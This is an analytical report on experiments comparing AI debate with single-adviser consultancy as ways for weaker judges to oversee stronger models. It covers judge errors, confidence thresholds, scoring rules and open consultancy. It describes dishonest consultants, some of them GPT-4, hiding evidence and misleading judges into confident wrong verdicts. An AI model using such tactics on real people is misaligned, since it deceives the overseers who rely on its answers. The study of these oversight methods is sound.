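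The personas were much worse at predicting an individual person's decisions. After a debate, a judge with a persona agreed with the matching human judge about 66% of the time, whereas two judges with accuracies of about 78% and 70% would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. Simulated judges like these would therefore be a poor way to find out which arguments make real people confidently wrong.

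In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate did not beat consultancy when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. Without an assigned belief, the model already answered about 85% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to 79% after debate and 77% after consultancy. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and the model probably knew most of the relevant facts from training.

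When they instructed the model to hold a true or false general belief, the two protocols had opposite effects.

| Claude Sonnet 4's assigned belief | Consultancy, before and after | Debate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| True | 92% to 75% | 91% to 93% |
| False | 11% to 21% | 13% to 8% |

Consultancy moved both groups towards 50%, as it would if the model often deferred to the consultant. Debate moved each group slightly further towards its assigned belief, perhaps because a judge who hears both sides can always find an argument for the answer it already favours. Carro and colleagues instructed the model to judge only from its assigned belief and the arguments, but also to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. They acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how the model handled these conflicting instructions.

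Other models reacted differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false assigned belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The smallest models' answers depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Without an assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the true case came first and 42% when it came second.

The AI judges' confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 became less confident after both protocols, whether or not its accuracy had improved. When every judge on a panel was a copy of this model, the judges assigned a false belief were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The worst case was Gemma-3-4B, after the researchers altered its internal activity to resemble that of a scientifically informed persona. Its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 28.4% after debate, while its mean confidence stayed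 at about 94.

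## What transcripts show about how judges go wrong

In the New York University experiment, judges were wrong less often in debate than in consultancy. To find out what misled them, Michael and colleagues reviewed every session between people that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged the mistakes that had contributed to it. Khan and colleagues later did the same for the 161 wrong verdicts in their main test with human judges.

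### Which mistakes were common

Michael and colleagues published their tags as percentages. These are all consistent with totals of 25 wrong consultancies and 24 wrong debates, so one session accounts for about four percentage points. Many sessions have more than one tag. The last two columns of the table divide each tag's count by all 96 consultancies or all 154 debates.

| Contributing mistake | Wrong consultancies | Wrong debates | Per 100 consultancies | Per 100 debates |
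|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 13 (52%) | – | 14 | – |
| Honest side used the evidence poorly | 5 (20%) | 11 (46%) | 5 | 7 |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 5 (20%) | 9 (38%) | 5 | 6 |
| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 6 (24%) | 7 (29%) | 6 | 5 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 2 (8%) | 6 (25%) | 2 | 4 |
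| Honest side did not respond to its opponent | 0 | 5 (21%) | 0 | 3 |
| Judge misread the question | 1 (4%) | 4 (17%) | 1 | 3 |
| Honest side said something false and was exposed | 1 (4%) | 2 (8%) | 1 | 1 |

Missed arguments contributed to about as many errors per 100 sessions in debates as in consultancies. They were involved in a larger share of errors in debates (38%, compared with 20% in consultancies) because judges made fewer errors in debates overall. The higher percentage therefore doesn't mean that judges were less attentive in debates.

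Hidden evidence contributed to 14 errors per 100 consultancies, which is more than debate's lead in accuracy over consultancy. In debates, where an opponent can quote whatever the dishonest side leaves out, the most common tag for errors was poor use of evidence by the honest side.

With so few cases, we can draw only rough conclusions. The 95% confidence interval is about a third to 70% for the 52% figure, and 28% to 65% for the 46% figure. Hidden evidence was clearly a common problem in consultancy, but the order of the leading mistakes in debate could easily be due to chance.

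The tags also depend on the researchers' judgment. The four who did the error analysis had all taken part as debaters and judges, and the paper reports no check of whether they agreed with one another. They tagged only the sessions that went wrong. Honest debaters may have used evidence just as poorly in many debates that they won, so the tags identify plausible causes but do not measure how much each mattered. For *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the researchers instead had Claude Opus label the behaviour of AI judges and critics, but they did not compare its labels with any made by people.

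Khan and colleagues' results make the main pattern more credible. Their percentages imply about 104 wrong verdicts in consultancy and 57 in debate. Failure to extract key evidence contributed to 74% of the consultancy errors, and poor use of evidence by the honest debater contributed to 67% of the debate errors. Often the story contained a passage that would have settled the question, but the honest debater did not quote it, sometimes repeating an old quotation instead. These omissions matter because judges depend on quotations. In a survey during the practice period, 13 of 16 judges said they mostly relied on them.

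The advisers in that experiment were language models, and different researchers did the tagging, so the agreement between the studies is informative. But several judges probably went wrong on the same question for the same reason.

### One question under both protocols

Michael and colleagues printed transcripts of several sessions on one question about *The Cool War*, a story in which a Soviet spy, Pashkov, has orders to change places with an American colonel. Along the way he sells small arms to some Cubans. The judge had to decide whether Pashkov wanted to use the Cubans as a scapegoat, which was the right answer, or to have them cause trouble for the Americans.

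In the debate, the dishonest debater had a good quotation, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans that "we favor any disturbance close to the United States". The honest debater quoted a later scene where the Cubans, arrested for having a cache of arms, say that "a fat little Russian" framed them. The judge overlooked the mention of arms and moved to 70% confidence in the wrong answer.

After the honest debater pointed out the oversight, the judge moved to 60% for the right answer and asked how Pashkov had framed anyone. The honest debater then quoted the decisive passage, in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he took from the Cubans in a stolen car. The dishonest debater did not contest it, and after three rounds the judge was 99% sure of the right answer.

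In the consultancy, a human consultant defended the wrong answer with the same quotation about a disturbance. The consultant's opening is almost identical to the dishonest debater's, so the same person probably wrote both. This session lasted 11 rounds. The judge asked what a dishonest debater would quote in favour of the other answer, and the consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but called the argument a tough sell. The judge then insisted on verified quotations, asked for a plot summary, and demanded the first and last 500 characters of the story, but none of these requests produced the decisive passage.

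The judge came close to finding the evidence. The consultant had mentioned that Pashkov pockets the Cubans' invoice, but not that he plants it in the car. The word numbers attached to the quotations show that one began about 30 words after Pashkov plants the invoice, and another ended fewer than 50 words before the Cubans say he framed them. If the judge had asked for the text around these two quotations instead of the beginning and end of the story, the consultant would have had to reveal the evidence or openly refuse.

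The judge was wrong but not confident, finishing 60% sure of the wrong answer and writing that evidence "could be being hidden here". Before the penalty for extra rounds, the judge's logarithmic score, which was used to rank judges, was only 0.3 bits lower than it would have been for an answer of 50%.

Michael and colleagues describe these transcripts as cherry-picked, from a question on which debate succeeded and consultancy failed. The two transcripts show how an opponent can supply missing evidence, but not how often this happens. The opponent also had to be competent. When two GPT-4 debaters argued about the same question, both quoted the invoice in the stolen car and each claimed that it supported its own answer. The judge called the argument circular and ended with a probability of 65% on the right answer.

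### Errors made with high confidence

The transcripts in the paper include three wrong verdicts given with at least 90% confidence. Two come from debates between people and one from a consultancy with an honest GPT-4, so none involves a dishonest human consultant.

In one of the debates, about *Stalemate in Space*, the judge was 99% sure of the wrong answer. In the story, Evelyn uses false memories to deceive Perat, an officer who can read minds. The right answer was that Perat trusted her because she had fooled him. The honest debater had a strong quotation from the start, that Perat "accepted her at her own face value".

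The dishonest debater claimed that Perat controlled Evelyn and had made her shoot her own father. The honest debater replied with a lie, that another woman had fired the shot. After this round, the judge was 75% sure of the right answer. The dishonest debater then quoted passages that placed only Perat and Evelyn at the scene, and over the next two rounds the judge became 99% sure of the wrong answer. The lie was not about whether Perat trusted Evelyn, but exposing it discredited the honest debater's whole case.

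The other debate, about *Jupiter's Joke*, is the one randomly chosen debate that ended in a wrong verdict at 90%. The honest debater had misread the story and said that some emeralds were already on Jupiter, when the hero was bringing them there. The judge called this the second "flat-out lie" from that side and felt comfortable voting against it for that reason alone. The dishonest debater had admitted to having no direct evidence for part of the wrong answer, that the inhabitants of Jupiter planned to hold the hero for ransom.

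In both debates, the opponent exposed a false statement, which is an opponent's role in the theory, and this made the judge confidently wrong. A false statement is strong evidence against a debater only if honest debaters rarely make one. Under the 2018 proposal's rule against liars, the judge in *Stalemate in Space* would have had to give the same verdict. Judges in this experiment did not have to follow that rule, but they usually punished obvious lies.

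In the third case, the suspicion that protects judges from dishonest consultants led the judge to reject an honest one. The consultant, GPT-4, correctly argued that *Out of the Iron Womb!* never explains why a murderer is hunting the hero, which no single quotation can prove. The judge stayed at 50% through four requests for more information, then jumped to 99% for the wrong answer because GPT-4 had offered evidence only when asked and had not disproved the alternative.

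A dishonest GPT-4 consultant came closest to deceiving a judge into a confident error. The question was why a man never leaves his apartment building, and the right answer was that he fears radiation. After three replies from GPT-4, the judge was 99% sure of the right answer. GPT-4 kept insisting that a spy in the lift had trapped the man, and after nine replies the judge was 80% sure of that wrong explanation.

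These cases suggest that judges may stay unsure when they suspect hidden evidence, but can become certain when they catch an adviser in a falsehood. There are far too few cases to establish this, and the paper does not report judges' confidence for each kind of mistake.

### How judges questioned consultants

In their feedback sessions, participants in the New York University experiment developed tactics for questioning consultants. Asking for evidence in favour of the other answer often failed, because a dishonest consultant could reply that the story contained none. Judges learned to ask for evidence against the other answer, which made that reply less useful to a dishonest consultant. They also presented their own account of how the other answer might be true, because a consultant trying to disprove it was more likely to be caught in a lie.

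To see what the consultant had left out, judges also asked for longer versions of particular quotations or for text from parts of the story the consultant had not covered. They then asked the consultant to explain the new text, which could lead a dishonest one into a contradiction.

Consultants also learned to appear cooperative, answer even unimportant questions and hide their frustration, especially when a judge seemed suspicious. Judges in turn warned one another not to trust a consultant just for engaging with their questions. The consultant in the Pashkov session replied agreeably to nearly every request but withheld the passage that mattered.

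In a consultancy about *Muck Man*, the judge's questioning succeeded. The story's "changelings" are people whose bodies doctors have altered for life on other planets. The right answer was that the main benefit of becoming one was efficient labour and a shorter prison sentence, but the consultant argued for superhuman powers. The judge used the word numbers to find gaps between quotations and asked the consultant to fill them. The consultant filled one gap but left out seven words from the middle. When the judge demanded the complete passage, the missing words were "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling".

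The judge was at first 75% sure of the wrong answer, but later moved from 60% to 90% for the right one and kept that verdict after nine rounds. Michael and colleagues say that such an outcome was unusual in consultancies.

Judges could question GPT-4 less carefully because it was a poor liar. They found that it often revealed the right answer when they asked about the other option or for a summary of the whole story.

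Khan and colleagues found some evidence that longer questioning helps AI judges too. In consultancy sessions of up to six rounds, the judges' accuracy rose with the number of rounds, and dishonest consultants became less persuasive. Honest consultants also became less persuasive, so part of the effect may have been that judges came to distrust consultants in general.

### What should change as persuaders improve

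Michael and colleagues predict that more skilled honest debaters will make fewer of the mistakes that lose debates, and that more skilled consultants will hide evidence better. The second prediction seems especially plausible for questions that draw on more material, because a patient judge can search for gaps in a short story with numbered words but not in a whole scientific literature.

If better use of evidence had reversed all 11 debate verdicts with that tag, accuracy in debate would have risen to about 92%, close to the ceiling that the researchers estimate for these questions. This calculation assumes that only honest debaters would improve. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest debaters probably would too, and that only further experiments can show which side would gain more.

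Experiments with AI judges support the first prediction better than the second. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate and that more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also found that training debaters to win made AI judges more accurate, but found no such relationship for consultants trained to persuade. These accuracy trends do not show which kinds of mistake became more or less common.

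Some mistakes may persist however well the debaters argue. A judge who misses a clear argument might miss a better one too. Judges who stop after one round could be made to continue only by changing the rules. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, 26% of the debate errors involved a right answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations, which would limit even an excellent honest debater.

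The effect on confident errors is harder to predict. If honest debaters stopped making false statements, judges could safely treat an exposed lie as strong evidence against the debater who told it, and errors like those in *Stalemate in Space* and *Jupiter's Joke* should become rarer. But Michael and colleagues also saw dishonest debaters convince judges that an honest opponent had lied. If judges punish lies more heavily, a convincing false accusation will help a dishonest debater more and leave the judge surer of the wrong answer.

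## How certain a judge must be before deciding

A judge's mistake does harm when somebody acts on the verdict, so one safeguard is to act only on verdicts the judge gives with enough confidence, and to leave the other questions undecided or check them with a better method. The comparison between debate and consultancy then depends partly on how researchers count the undecided questions.

### Three ways to score the same sessions

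Suppose judges decide 100 debates and 100 consultancies, and reach 90% confidence in 60 of each. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Confident judgments | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong among those | 6 | 12 |
| Other judgments | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong among those | 10 | 14 |
| Accuracy if every judge must answer | 84% | 74% |
| Accuracy among confident judgments | 90% | 80% |
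| Share of all sessions with a confident, right judgment | 54% | 48% |

If researchers make every judge answer, a verdict at 51% confidence counts as much as one at 99%. They can instead set aside judgments below a confidence threshold and measure the accuracy of the rest (selective accuracy), but they then need to report the share they keep (coverage, here 60%). They can also count an unconvinced judge as not correct, which makes sense if the protocol is meant to convince a doubtful person of the truth. Debate leads a single adviser by 10 points under the first two methods and by 6 under the third.

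Counting unconvinced judges as failures hides the difference between doubt and confident error. Of the 46 failures in debate, only 6 are confident errors, and in 30 the judge was unconvinced but leaned towards the right answer. This method can also reverse the ranking of debate and consultancy. Suppose the debate judges were more cautious, with 50 confident judgments (4 wrong) and 50 others (12 wrong). Accuracy would still be 84% if everyone had to answer, and 92% among confident judgments. Debate would produce a third as many confident errors as consultancy, but it would rank lower because only 46% of debates would end with a confident, right judgment, compared with 48% of consultancies.

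Setting aside uncertain answers is an old idea in statistics. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), a paper on automated job interviews, credits Chow with formalising the trade-off between errors and rejected cases, and stresses that the reliability of the decisions kept means little without the coverage (the share of cases decided). *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes an AI system that assesses scientific claims, answering if its confidence is at least a threshold τ and otherwise abstaining. Anyone with the recorded confidence scores can vary τ without running the system again, as debate researchers have done with their judges' scores.

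The right threshold depends on the costs. If a wrong decision costs £1,000 and a reliable check costs £100, acting on a verdict is cheaper than checking it when the chance of error is below 10%, so the threshold should be 90%. This works only if the judges are well calibrated. In the first invented example, judges reported at least 90% confidence in all the verdicts classed as confident, but 10% of those verdicts were wrong in debate and 20% in consultancy. Acting on a confident debate verdict therefore costs £100 on average, the same as checking it, while acting on a confident consultancy verdict costs £200, so checking all of the consultancy verdicts would be cheaper.

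### What happens when researchers discard unsure verdicts

Three experiments with human judges measured how accurate the more confident verdicts were after debate. The confident error figures in this table are calculated from the published accuracy and coverage.

| | Khan and colleagues, static debate | Michael and colleagues, human debate | Carro and colleagues, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 75% | 95% | 85 out of 100 |
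| Accuracy with no threshold | 88% | 84% | 61.3% |
| Accuracy of judgments kept | 94% | 88% | 75.0% |
| Share of judgments kept | 65% | Not reported | 27.6% |
| Confident errors per 100 judgments | 4 | Unknown | 7 |
| Matching figure for consultancy | In a chart only | None | None |

Khan and colleagues provide the only direct comparison of the two protocols. At every confidence threshold they applied, the judgments that met it were more accurate in debate than in consultancy. The results were similar when they combined the main test with the practice batches, which gave 3,315 judgments in total. But their text gives figures only for static debate at the 75% threshold, so readers have to get the size of debate's lead from a chart.

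Those figures show that in static debate, more confident judgments were more often right. Of every 100 judgments, the threshold removes 35, of which about 27 were right and 8 were wrong. Those 8 are about two thirds of all the errors. If the removed judgments counted as failures, static debate would score 61%.

Debate's higher selective accuracy does not guarantee fewer confident errors per 100 sessions, because consultancy judges might seldom have reached the threshold. If 15% of the confident consultancy verdicts were wrong, about a quarter of all consultancy verdicts would have to reach 75% confidence to match debate's 4 confident errors per 100 sessions. The actual share was probably higher, because judges were only slightly less confident on average in consultancies. Consultancy therefore probably produced more confident errors, both per 100 sessions and as a share of confident verdicts,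 at least at this threshold. The confidence scale stopped at 95%, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if judges had to be 99% sure.

Michael and colleagues found a less encouraging result. In their debates between people, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. Well-calibrated judges would have been wrong in at most 5% of such cases, but these judges were wrong 12% of the time. Accepting only verdicts this confident raised accuracy by just 4 percentage points over accepting every verdict, whereas Khan and colleagues' much lower threshold raised it by 6.

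The judges' control over when to stop may explain part of this difference. A judge who can continue until they feel sure will often finish with high confidence, so high confidence may be a weaker sign that the question was easy. We don't know what share of verdicts reached 95% confidence, so we cannot check this explanation or count the confident errors. There were about 6 confident errors per 100 debates if half the verdicts reached that level, and about 9 if three quarters did.

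Carro and colleagues combined judges who had read a debate in their main experiment with others who had read one before a group discussion. Accuracy was 61.3% among all judges, 74.0% among those who reported a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% among those who reported at least 85. The published percentages fit a total of 217 judges, with 60 reporting at least 85 and 15 of those 60 being wrong, an error rate of 25% (95% confidence interval about 16% to 37%).

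Raising the threshold from 75 to 85 improved accuracy by only one point. The 157 judgments below 85 were right about 56% of the time, not much better than guessing. Anyone who needed reliable answers would have had to discard nearly three quarters of the judgments, and a quarter of the rest would still have been wrong. Ratings on this scale are not stated probabilities, so these thresholds are not directly comparable with those in the story experiments.

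Carro and colleagues give no threshold results for human judges in consultancy. Those judges were right only 49% of the time overall, so a threshold would have needed to work much better there to match debate. If confidence had been as informative as it was in debate, a threshold of 85 would have raised accuracy in consultancy to about 64%. With the same coverage as in debate, that would have meant 10 confident errors per 100 sessions, compared with 7 in debate. If confidence had carried no information, accuracy would have stayed at 49%, and the same coverage would have produced 14 confident errors per 100 sessions. Coverage was probably higher in consultancy, because judges there reported higher average confidence, which would mean even more confident errors.

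Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims gives reason to expect that judges' confidence is less informative in consultancy than in debate. Judges often became surer when the consultant agreed with what they already believed, whether or not they were right, and often resisted when the consultant disagreed. A confidence threshold would therefore keep many verdicts from judges who had only heard their own opinion repeated. Final judgments also correlated more strongly with the truth after debate (0.41) than after consultancy (0.20), although these correlations don't show how accurate judges were at any particular threshold.

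Confidence thresholds work less well with AI judges. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, debate was again more accurate than consultancy at every level of coverage. But the model was so overconfident, especially in consultancy, that its accuracy was fairly low even on the verdicts it was most confident about.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of AI judges that pass uncertain cases to a stronger model, shows how debate researchers could report confident errors. For each judge, it reports how many judgments had at least 90% confidence, how many of those were wrong, and what share of the judge's total errors these confident errors made up. On one set of questions, GPT-4.1 mini made few confident errors only because it was rarely confident, so it also gave few verdicts confident enough to accept.

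The study also examines how many labelled examples people need to choose a threshold. Its stricter rule accepts a threshold only if the data show with 95% confidence that accuracy will fall no more than two points below the stronger model's. Debate is meant for questions without known answers, so its threshold would have to come from easier questions, where judges may be better calibrated.

### How the New York University experiment scored confidence

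Michael and colleagues did not require their judges to reach any particular level of confidence. They used a score that made confident errors expensive and charged a small price for each extra round:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

The best possible score is 0. The table leaves out the penalty for extra rounds, and its last column applies only if the judge is well calibrated.

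| Confidence in the chosen answer | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 60% | −0.74 | −1.32 | −0.97 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 | −0.47 |
| 92% | −0.12 | −3.64 | −0.40 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −0.08 |

A judge who is 99% sure of the wrong answer gives the right one a probability of 1% and scores log₂(0.01), or −6.64. A judge who is 60% sure of the wrong answer scores log₂(0.4), or −1.32, so the penalty for the more confident mistake is about five times as large.

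This is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that judges get the best average score only by reporting what they really believe. A judge who is right 88% of the time, like the surest judges in human debate, would average −0.53 by reporting 88%. Reporting 95% would lower the average only slightly, to −0.58, but reporting 99% would lower it to −0.81. The rule strongly discourages claims of near certainty but does little to stop a judge from overstating 88% confidence as 95%.

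Judges also have to understand the scoring rule. During training, Khan and colleagues showed their judges a quadratic score, another proper rule, which penalises the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Many judges wrongly thought the best strategy was always to report the highest possible confidence. A judge who is 70% sure would lose 0.21 on average by reporting 70% and 0.27 by reporting 95%. Khan and colleagues removed the score, told judges to aim for good calibration, and had them play a calibration training game for one to two hours.

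Michael and colleagues instead showed judges a bar chart of the score they would get if each answer were right. Their judges were still overconfident when they were more than 90% sure, while the judges trained by Khan and colleagues were underconfident in debates. The experiments differed in too many other ways to attribute this difference to the training.

### When it pays to hear another round

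The penalty of 0.05 per round is meant to stop judges from continuing until the debaters have revealed most of the story. Michael and colleagues chose its size by considering a judge who is 90% sure. If calibrated, this judge can expect a score of −0.469 by stopping. At 92% confidence, the expected score would be −0.402, an improvement of 0.067, which is more than the penalty. The judge should therefore continue even to gain two percentage points of confidence, since the break-even point is about 91.5%.

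This calculation treats the rise to 92% as certain, but a calibrated judge who knew that the next round would raise their confidence would already have raised it. A likely rise has to be balanced by a small chance of a fall. Suppose the judge will probably reach 92%, but has about a 5% chance of dropping to 50%. The average gain is then only 0.038, so the judge should stop. If the judge instead has a 2.4% chance of dropping to 10%, because the opponent might expose a serious mistake, the average gain is 0.065 and the judge should continue. Another round is therefore worthwhile when it might reveal that the judge is badly wrong, but usually not when it would only reassure the judge slightly.

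If the next round will either settle the question completely or change nothing, a judge who is 60% sure should continue when the chance of settling it is above 5%. That threshold rises to 11% at 90% confidence and 62% at 99%. Above about 99.4% confidence, even a guaranteed answer would not be worth the charge for another round.

Judges' scores averaged −0.89 in human debate, −1.24 in human consultancy, −1.20 in GPT-4 debate and −1.16 in GPT-4 consultancy. Michael and colleagues point out that judges in the last three conditions would have done better on average by answering 50% at the start and stopping, which scores −1. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for most of the shortfall in human consultancy, where judges kept asking for more rounds but learned little from them.

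In human debates, the more serious problem was that judges stopped too soon. A third of the errors came when the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides. Michael and colleagues suggest that another round took time and effort that the score did not account for. The judges' only reward for the extra work was their place on the leaderboard.

Overconfidence probably contributed too. A judge who feels 97% sure expects to score −0.19 by stopping, and should continue only if the next round has at least a 26% chance of settling the question. If judges who feel this sure are right only 88% of the time, a chance of about 9% is enough to justify continuing. Judges who overestimate their accuracy will therefore stop too early even when they follow the scoring rule perfectly.

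### A compulsory extra round

Michael and colleagues propose rewarding correct verdicts more and making judges wait at least one more round after the opening statements and any time they change sides. A judge who decides right after the opening statements has seen no rebuttals. A judge who has just changed sides has usually found a new reason to believe one answer, and the debater defending the other answer has not had a chance to respond to it.

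If the extra round had corrected all eight errors that followed an early stop, accuracy in human debate would have risen from 84% to about 90%. That is an upper limit, since some judges would have kept the wrong answer. Judges who had stopped early with the right answer might also have changed their minds, and the error analysis did not count them.

Khan and colleagues fixed their sessions at three rounds partly to keep judges from stopping early. In a survey of 16 of their judges during the practice period, none said they usually decided after the first round, and seven said more than three rounds would be useful. Extra rounds helped their AI judges in consultancy, but a third round of debate did not.

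When a debate has a fixed length, debaters know which turn is their last and can use it to make claims that nobody will answer. Michael and colleagues recommend that debaters always have to argue as if another turn might follow. Adding a compulsory extra round to an open-ended debate would keep judges from stopping it too early, and debaters would still have to argue this way.

Debates often ended too early in pilot sessions where the judge could not intervene and the debate stopped when both debaters agreed to end it. The honest debater, who had read the story, tended to overestimate how convincing the argument was to someone who had not.

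### Deciding only on positive proof

A judge can also require a particular kind of evidence before deciding. Michael and colleagues suggest that, in the worst case, judges could decide a debate only when one side has positively proved its answer. An opponent's failure to refute a claim would not be enough. This would help when an argument is too long for the honest debater to find its flaw. The judge would leave the question undecided instead of accepting an unrefuted falsehood, provided the judge did not mistake the long argument for a proof.

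*When AI Should Not Decide* proposes something similar for job interviews. An applicant's partial account of their experience may support neither a good nor a bad rating, however confident the assessor feels, so the paper's method requires certain conditions to be met before anyone acts on the assessment. This is much like the position of a judge in consultancy when the consultant's quotations all support the same answer but the judge can't see most of the story.

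The burden-of-proof rule has a drawback because, in the original theory, an opponent's silence is valuable evidence. If a skilled opponent would have found any flaw, a judge can accept an unrefuted claim without checking all of it. A short debate could therefore settle a question whose full proof would be far too long for the judge to read. Under the rule, the proof has to fit into the debate and the judge has to be able to follow it. In the complexity analogy, this brings the problems that debate can settle closer to those a judge could settle with a single adviser.

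Some true answers also have no positive proof, such as the answer that a story never explains why a murderer is hunting the hero. The honest debater cannot quote a missing explanation, but can challenge the opponent to quote one. If a competent opponent fails, the judge has good reason to believe there is no explanation. A judge who insisted on positive proof would have to leave this question undecided.

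How much an unrefuted claim should count depends on how often the opponent refutes false claims. Assuming the opponent never convincingly refutes a true claim, a missing refutation only doubles the odds that a claim is true if the opponent misses half of all false claims, but multiplies them by 20 if the opponent misses one in twenty. Michael and colleagues therefore expect judges to rely more on missing refutations as debaters improve and as judges learn how skilled the debaters are. They did not test the burden-of-proof rule, so nobody knows how many questions it would leave undecided or how many confident errors it would prevent.

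### No experiment has randomly varied the standard

No AI debate experiment appears to have randomly assigned judges to different standards of certainty. The threshold results all come from researchers discarding less confident verdicts afterwards. Judges who knew in advance that they had to be 90% sure might ask more questions and hear more rounds, which could make their verdicts more accurate. Or they might report 90% when they felt 80% sure, just to finish, and the threshold would then admit more errors than the existing results suggest.

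## Studies in which the adviser is usually right

Judges in consultancy know that their adviser may well be lying, but people who use a real AI assistant know that it answers most of their questions correctly. Relying on an assistant may therefore work better than consultancy, which would make consultancy a weak baseline to compare debate with.

Roger (2024) made this objection in *Open consultancy* and proposed a harder test, in which debate has to beat a consultant that chooses its own answer. This kind of consultancy is also simpler to run. Michael and colleagues had defended the coin toss as a way to measure the worst case, an adviser that has learned to deceive. In a reply to Roger, one of the researchers who ran the consultancy experiments added that the even odds were meant to make differences between protocols easier to detect, not to be a way of consulting AI systems in practice.

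### How much the base rate matters

In the New York University experiment, judges were right 60% of the time with dishonest human consultants and about 88% of the time with honest ones. If the consultant is right in a share q of sessions, and judges behave as they did then, their accuracy is

0.88q + 0.60(1 − q)

This equals the 84% accuracy of human debate when q is about 86%.

| Consultant is right | Judges' accuracy, same behaviour | False arguments believed, per 100 sessions | True arguments rejected, per 100 sessions | Accuracy if judges always agree |
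|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 20 | 6 | 50% |
| 75% | 81% | 10 | 9 | 75% |
| 86% | 84% | 6 | 10 | 86% |
| 95% | 87% | 2 | 11 | 95% |

The main assumption, which is unlikely to hold, is that judges would behave the same with a consultant they had more reason to trust. The judges in New York rejected about one honest consultant in eight because they expected lies. Once the consultant is right more than about 83% of the time, a judge with this habit would be right more often by always agreeing, without reading anything.

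Judges who learned to always accept the adviser's answer would never reject a true argument, and would err only when the adviser misled them. If the adviser were right 86% of the time, they would make 14 errors per 100 questions. Judges who reported 86% confidence would be perfectly calibrated and make no errors at 90% confidence or above. If they trusted the adviser so much that they reported 95%, all 14 would be confident errors.

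The calculation also treats a mistaken adviser like a lying one. A usually reliable model that makes a mistake may show none of the evasions that gave some dishonest consultants away, and the questions it gets wrong are probably harder than average. Each of the two accuracy rates comes from only about 48 sessions, so the true rates could be different. If judges were really right only 84% of the time with honest consultants, and their behaviour didn't change, consultancy would match debate only if the consultant were never wrong.

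Equal accuracy would not make the protocols equally safe, either. The debate judges did not know which answer a usually reliable model would have preferred. Suppose someone knows the model's answer, which is right 86% of the time, and accepts it only if the judge agrees. The same accuracy rates then give these results per 100 questions.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees with the model's answer | 81 | 74 |
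| Wrong answers among those | 6 | 2 |
| Chance that an accepted answer is right | 93% | 97% |
| Judge disagrees with the model's answer | 19 | 26 |
| Chance that the model was right anyway | 55% | 54% |

At the base rate where debate and consultancy are equally accurate, debate would let through about a third as many wrong answers as consultancy, but seven more questions would need checking. This assumes that debate works equally well on questions the model gets wrong, although both protocols are probably less accurate on those.

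### Letting the consultant choose its answer

Roger calls his alternative open consultancy. A consultant picks an answer and argues for it, and a judge estimates how likely the answer is to be right. Developers use that estimate as the consultant's reward in training. After training, people accept whichever answer the consultant picks. This is close to how companies already train assistants with human feedback.

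Roger argues that the method can work even on a model inclined to deceive. If true answers are easier to argue for, the model has to choose them to maximize its reward. He also expects open consultancy to beat debate in some situations. For example, if judges are so erratic that they find a true case convincing only slightly more often than a false one, a single debate between the two would be little better than chance. But a consultant that can predict these averages would always choose the true answer, because it earns more reward on average.

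Another advantage is that the consultant can work out the answer before committing to one. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to start a long calculation in front of the judge, since half the time the result will favour the opponent. Roger estimated a 70% chance that open consultancy, with proper training, would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on the QuALITY stories.

In a reply collected in *All of Akbir Khan's Comments + Replies*, Akbir Khan argued that how convincing an argument is depends on the protocol. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one might accept it, whichever it was. In a debate, the judge has to compare the two and can accept only one. In the 2024 experiments Khan led with persuasive language models, judges did better when they could make this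 comparison.

The disagreement matters most when the false answer is more convincing. An ordinary consultant, whose answer is assigned by coin toss, would still defend the truth half the time, but an open consultant seeking reward would defend the falsehood every time. Roger agreed that debate will probably work better with very capable AI systems, because the interaction between arguments often matters, but he considers it an open question when this will start and on which tasks.

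The researcher who defended the coin toss thought open consultancy should be compared with an open form of debate. The model would argue for the answer it expects to win with, against the next most likely one, and the judge could see the predicted chances of each. The judge would then start with the same information as someone hearing an open consultant. The second table above is a crude version of this comparison. The researcher also worried that judges would stop paying attention once the model became reasonably trustworthy. One remedy is to focus judges on the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong, which would bring the odds of it being right back towards 50%.

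### Answering what they know and deferring on the rest

An early experiment suggested that people can supervise a usually reliable adviser just by talking to it. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had people answer difficult questions with the help of a language model that made mistakes. These people did better than both the model alone and people without it. The researchers thought that cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts had helped.

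*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the transcripts and suggests a simpler explanation. People may have answered the general knowledge questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

An invented example shows how well a person can do by deferring only on questions they can't answer. Out of 100 questions, the person knows the answers to 40 and would guess the rest, scoring 70. The model is right on 75% of questions of every kind. If the person answers the 40 and defers on the other 60, the pair gets 85 right, more than either would alone. The person still catches none of the model's mistakes on those 60 questions, so they believe a false answer in all 15 of the pair's errors.

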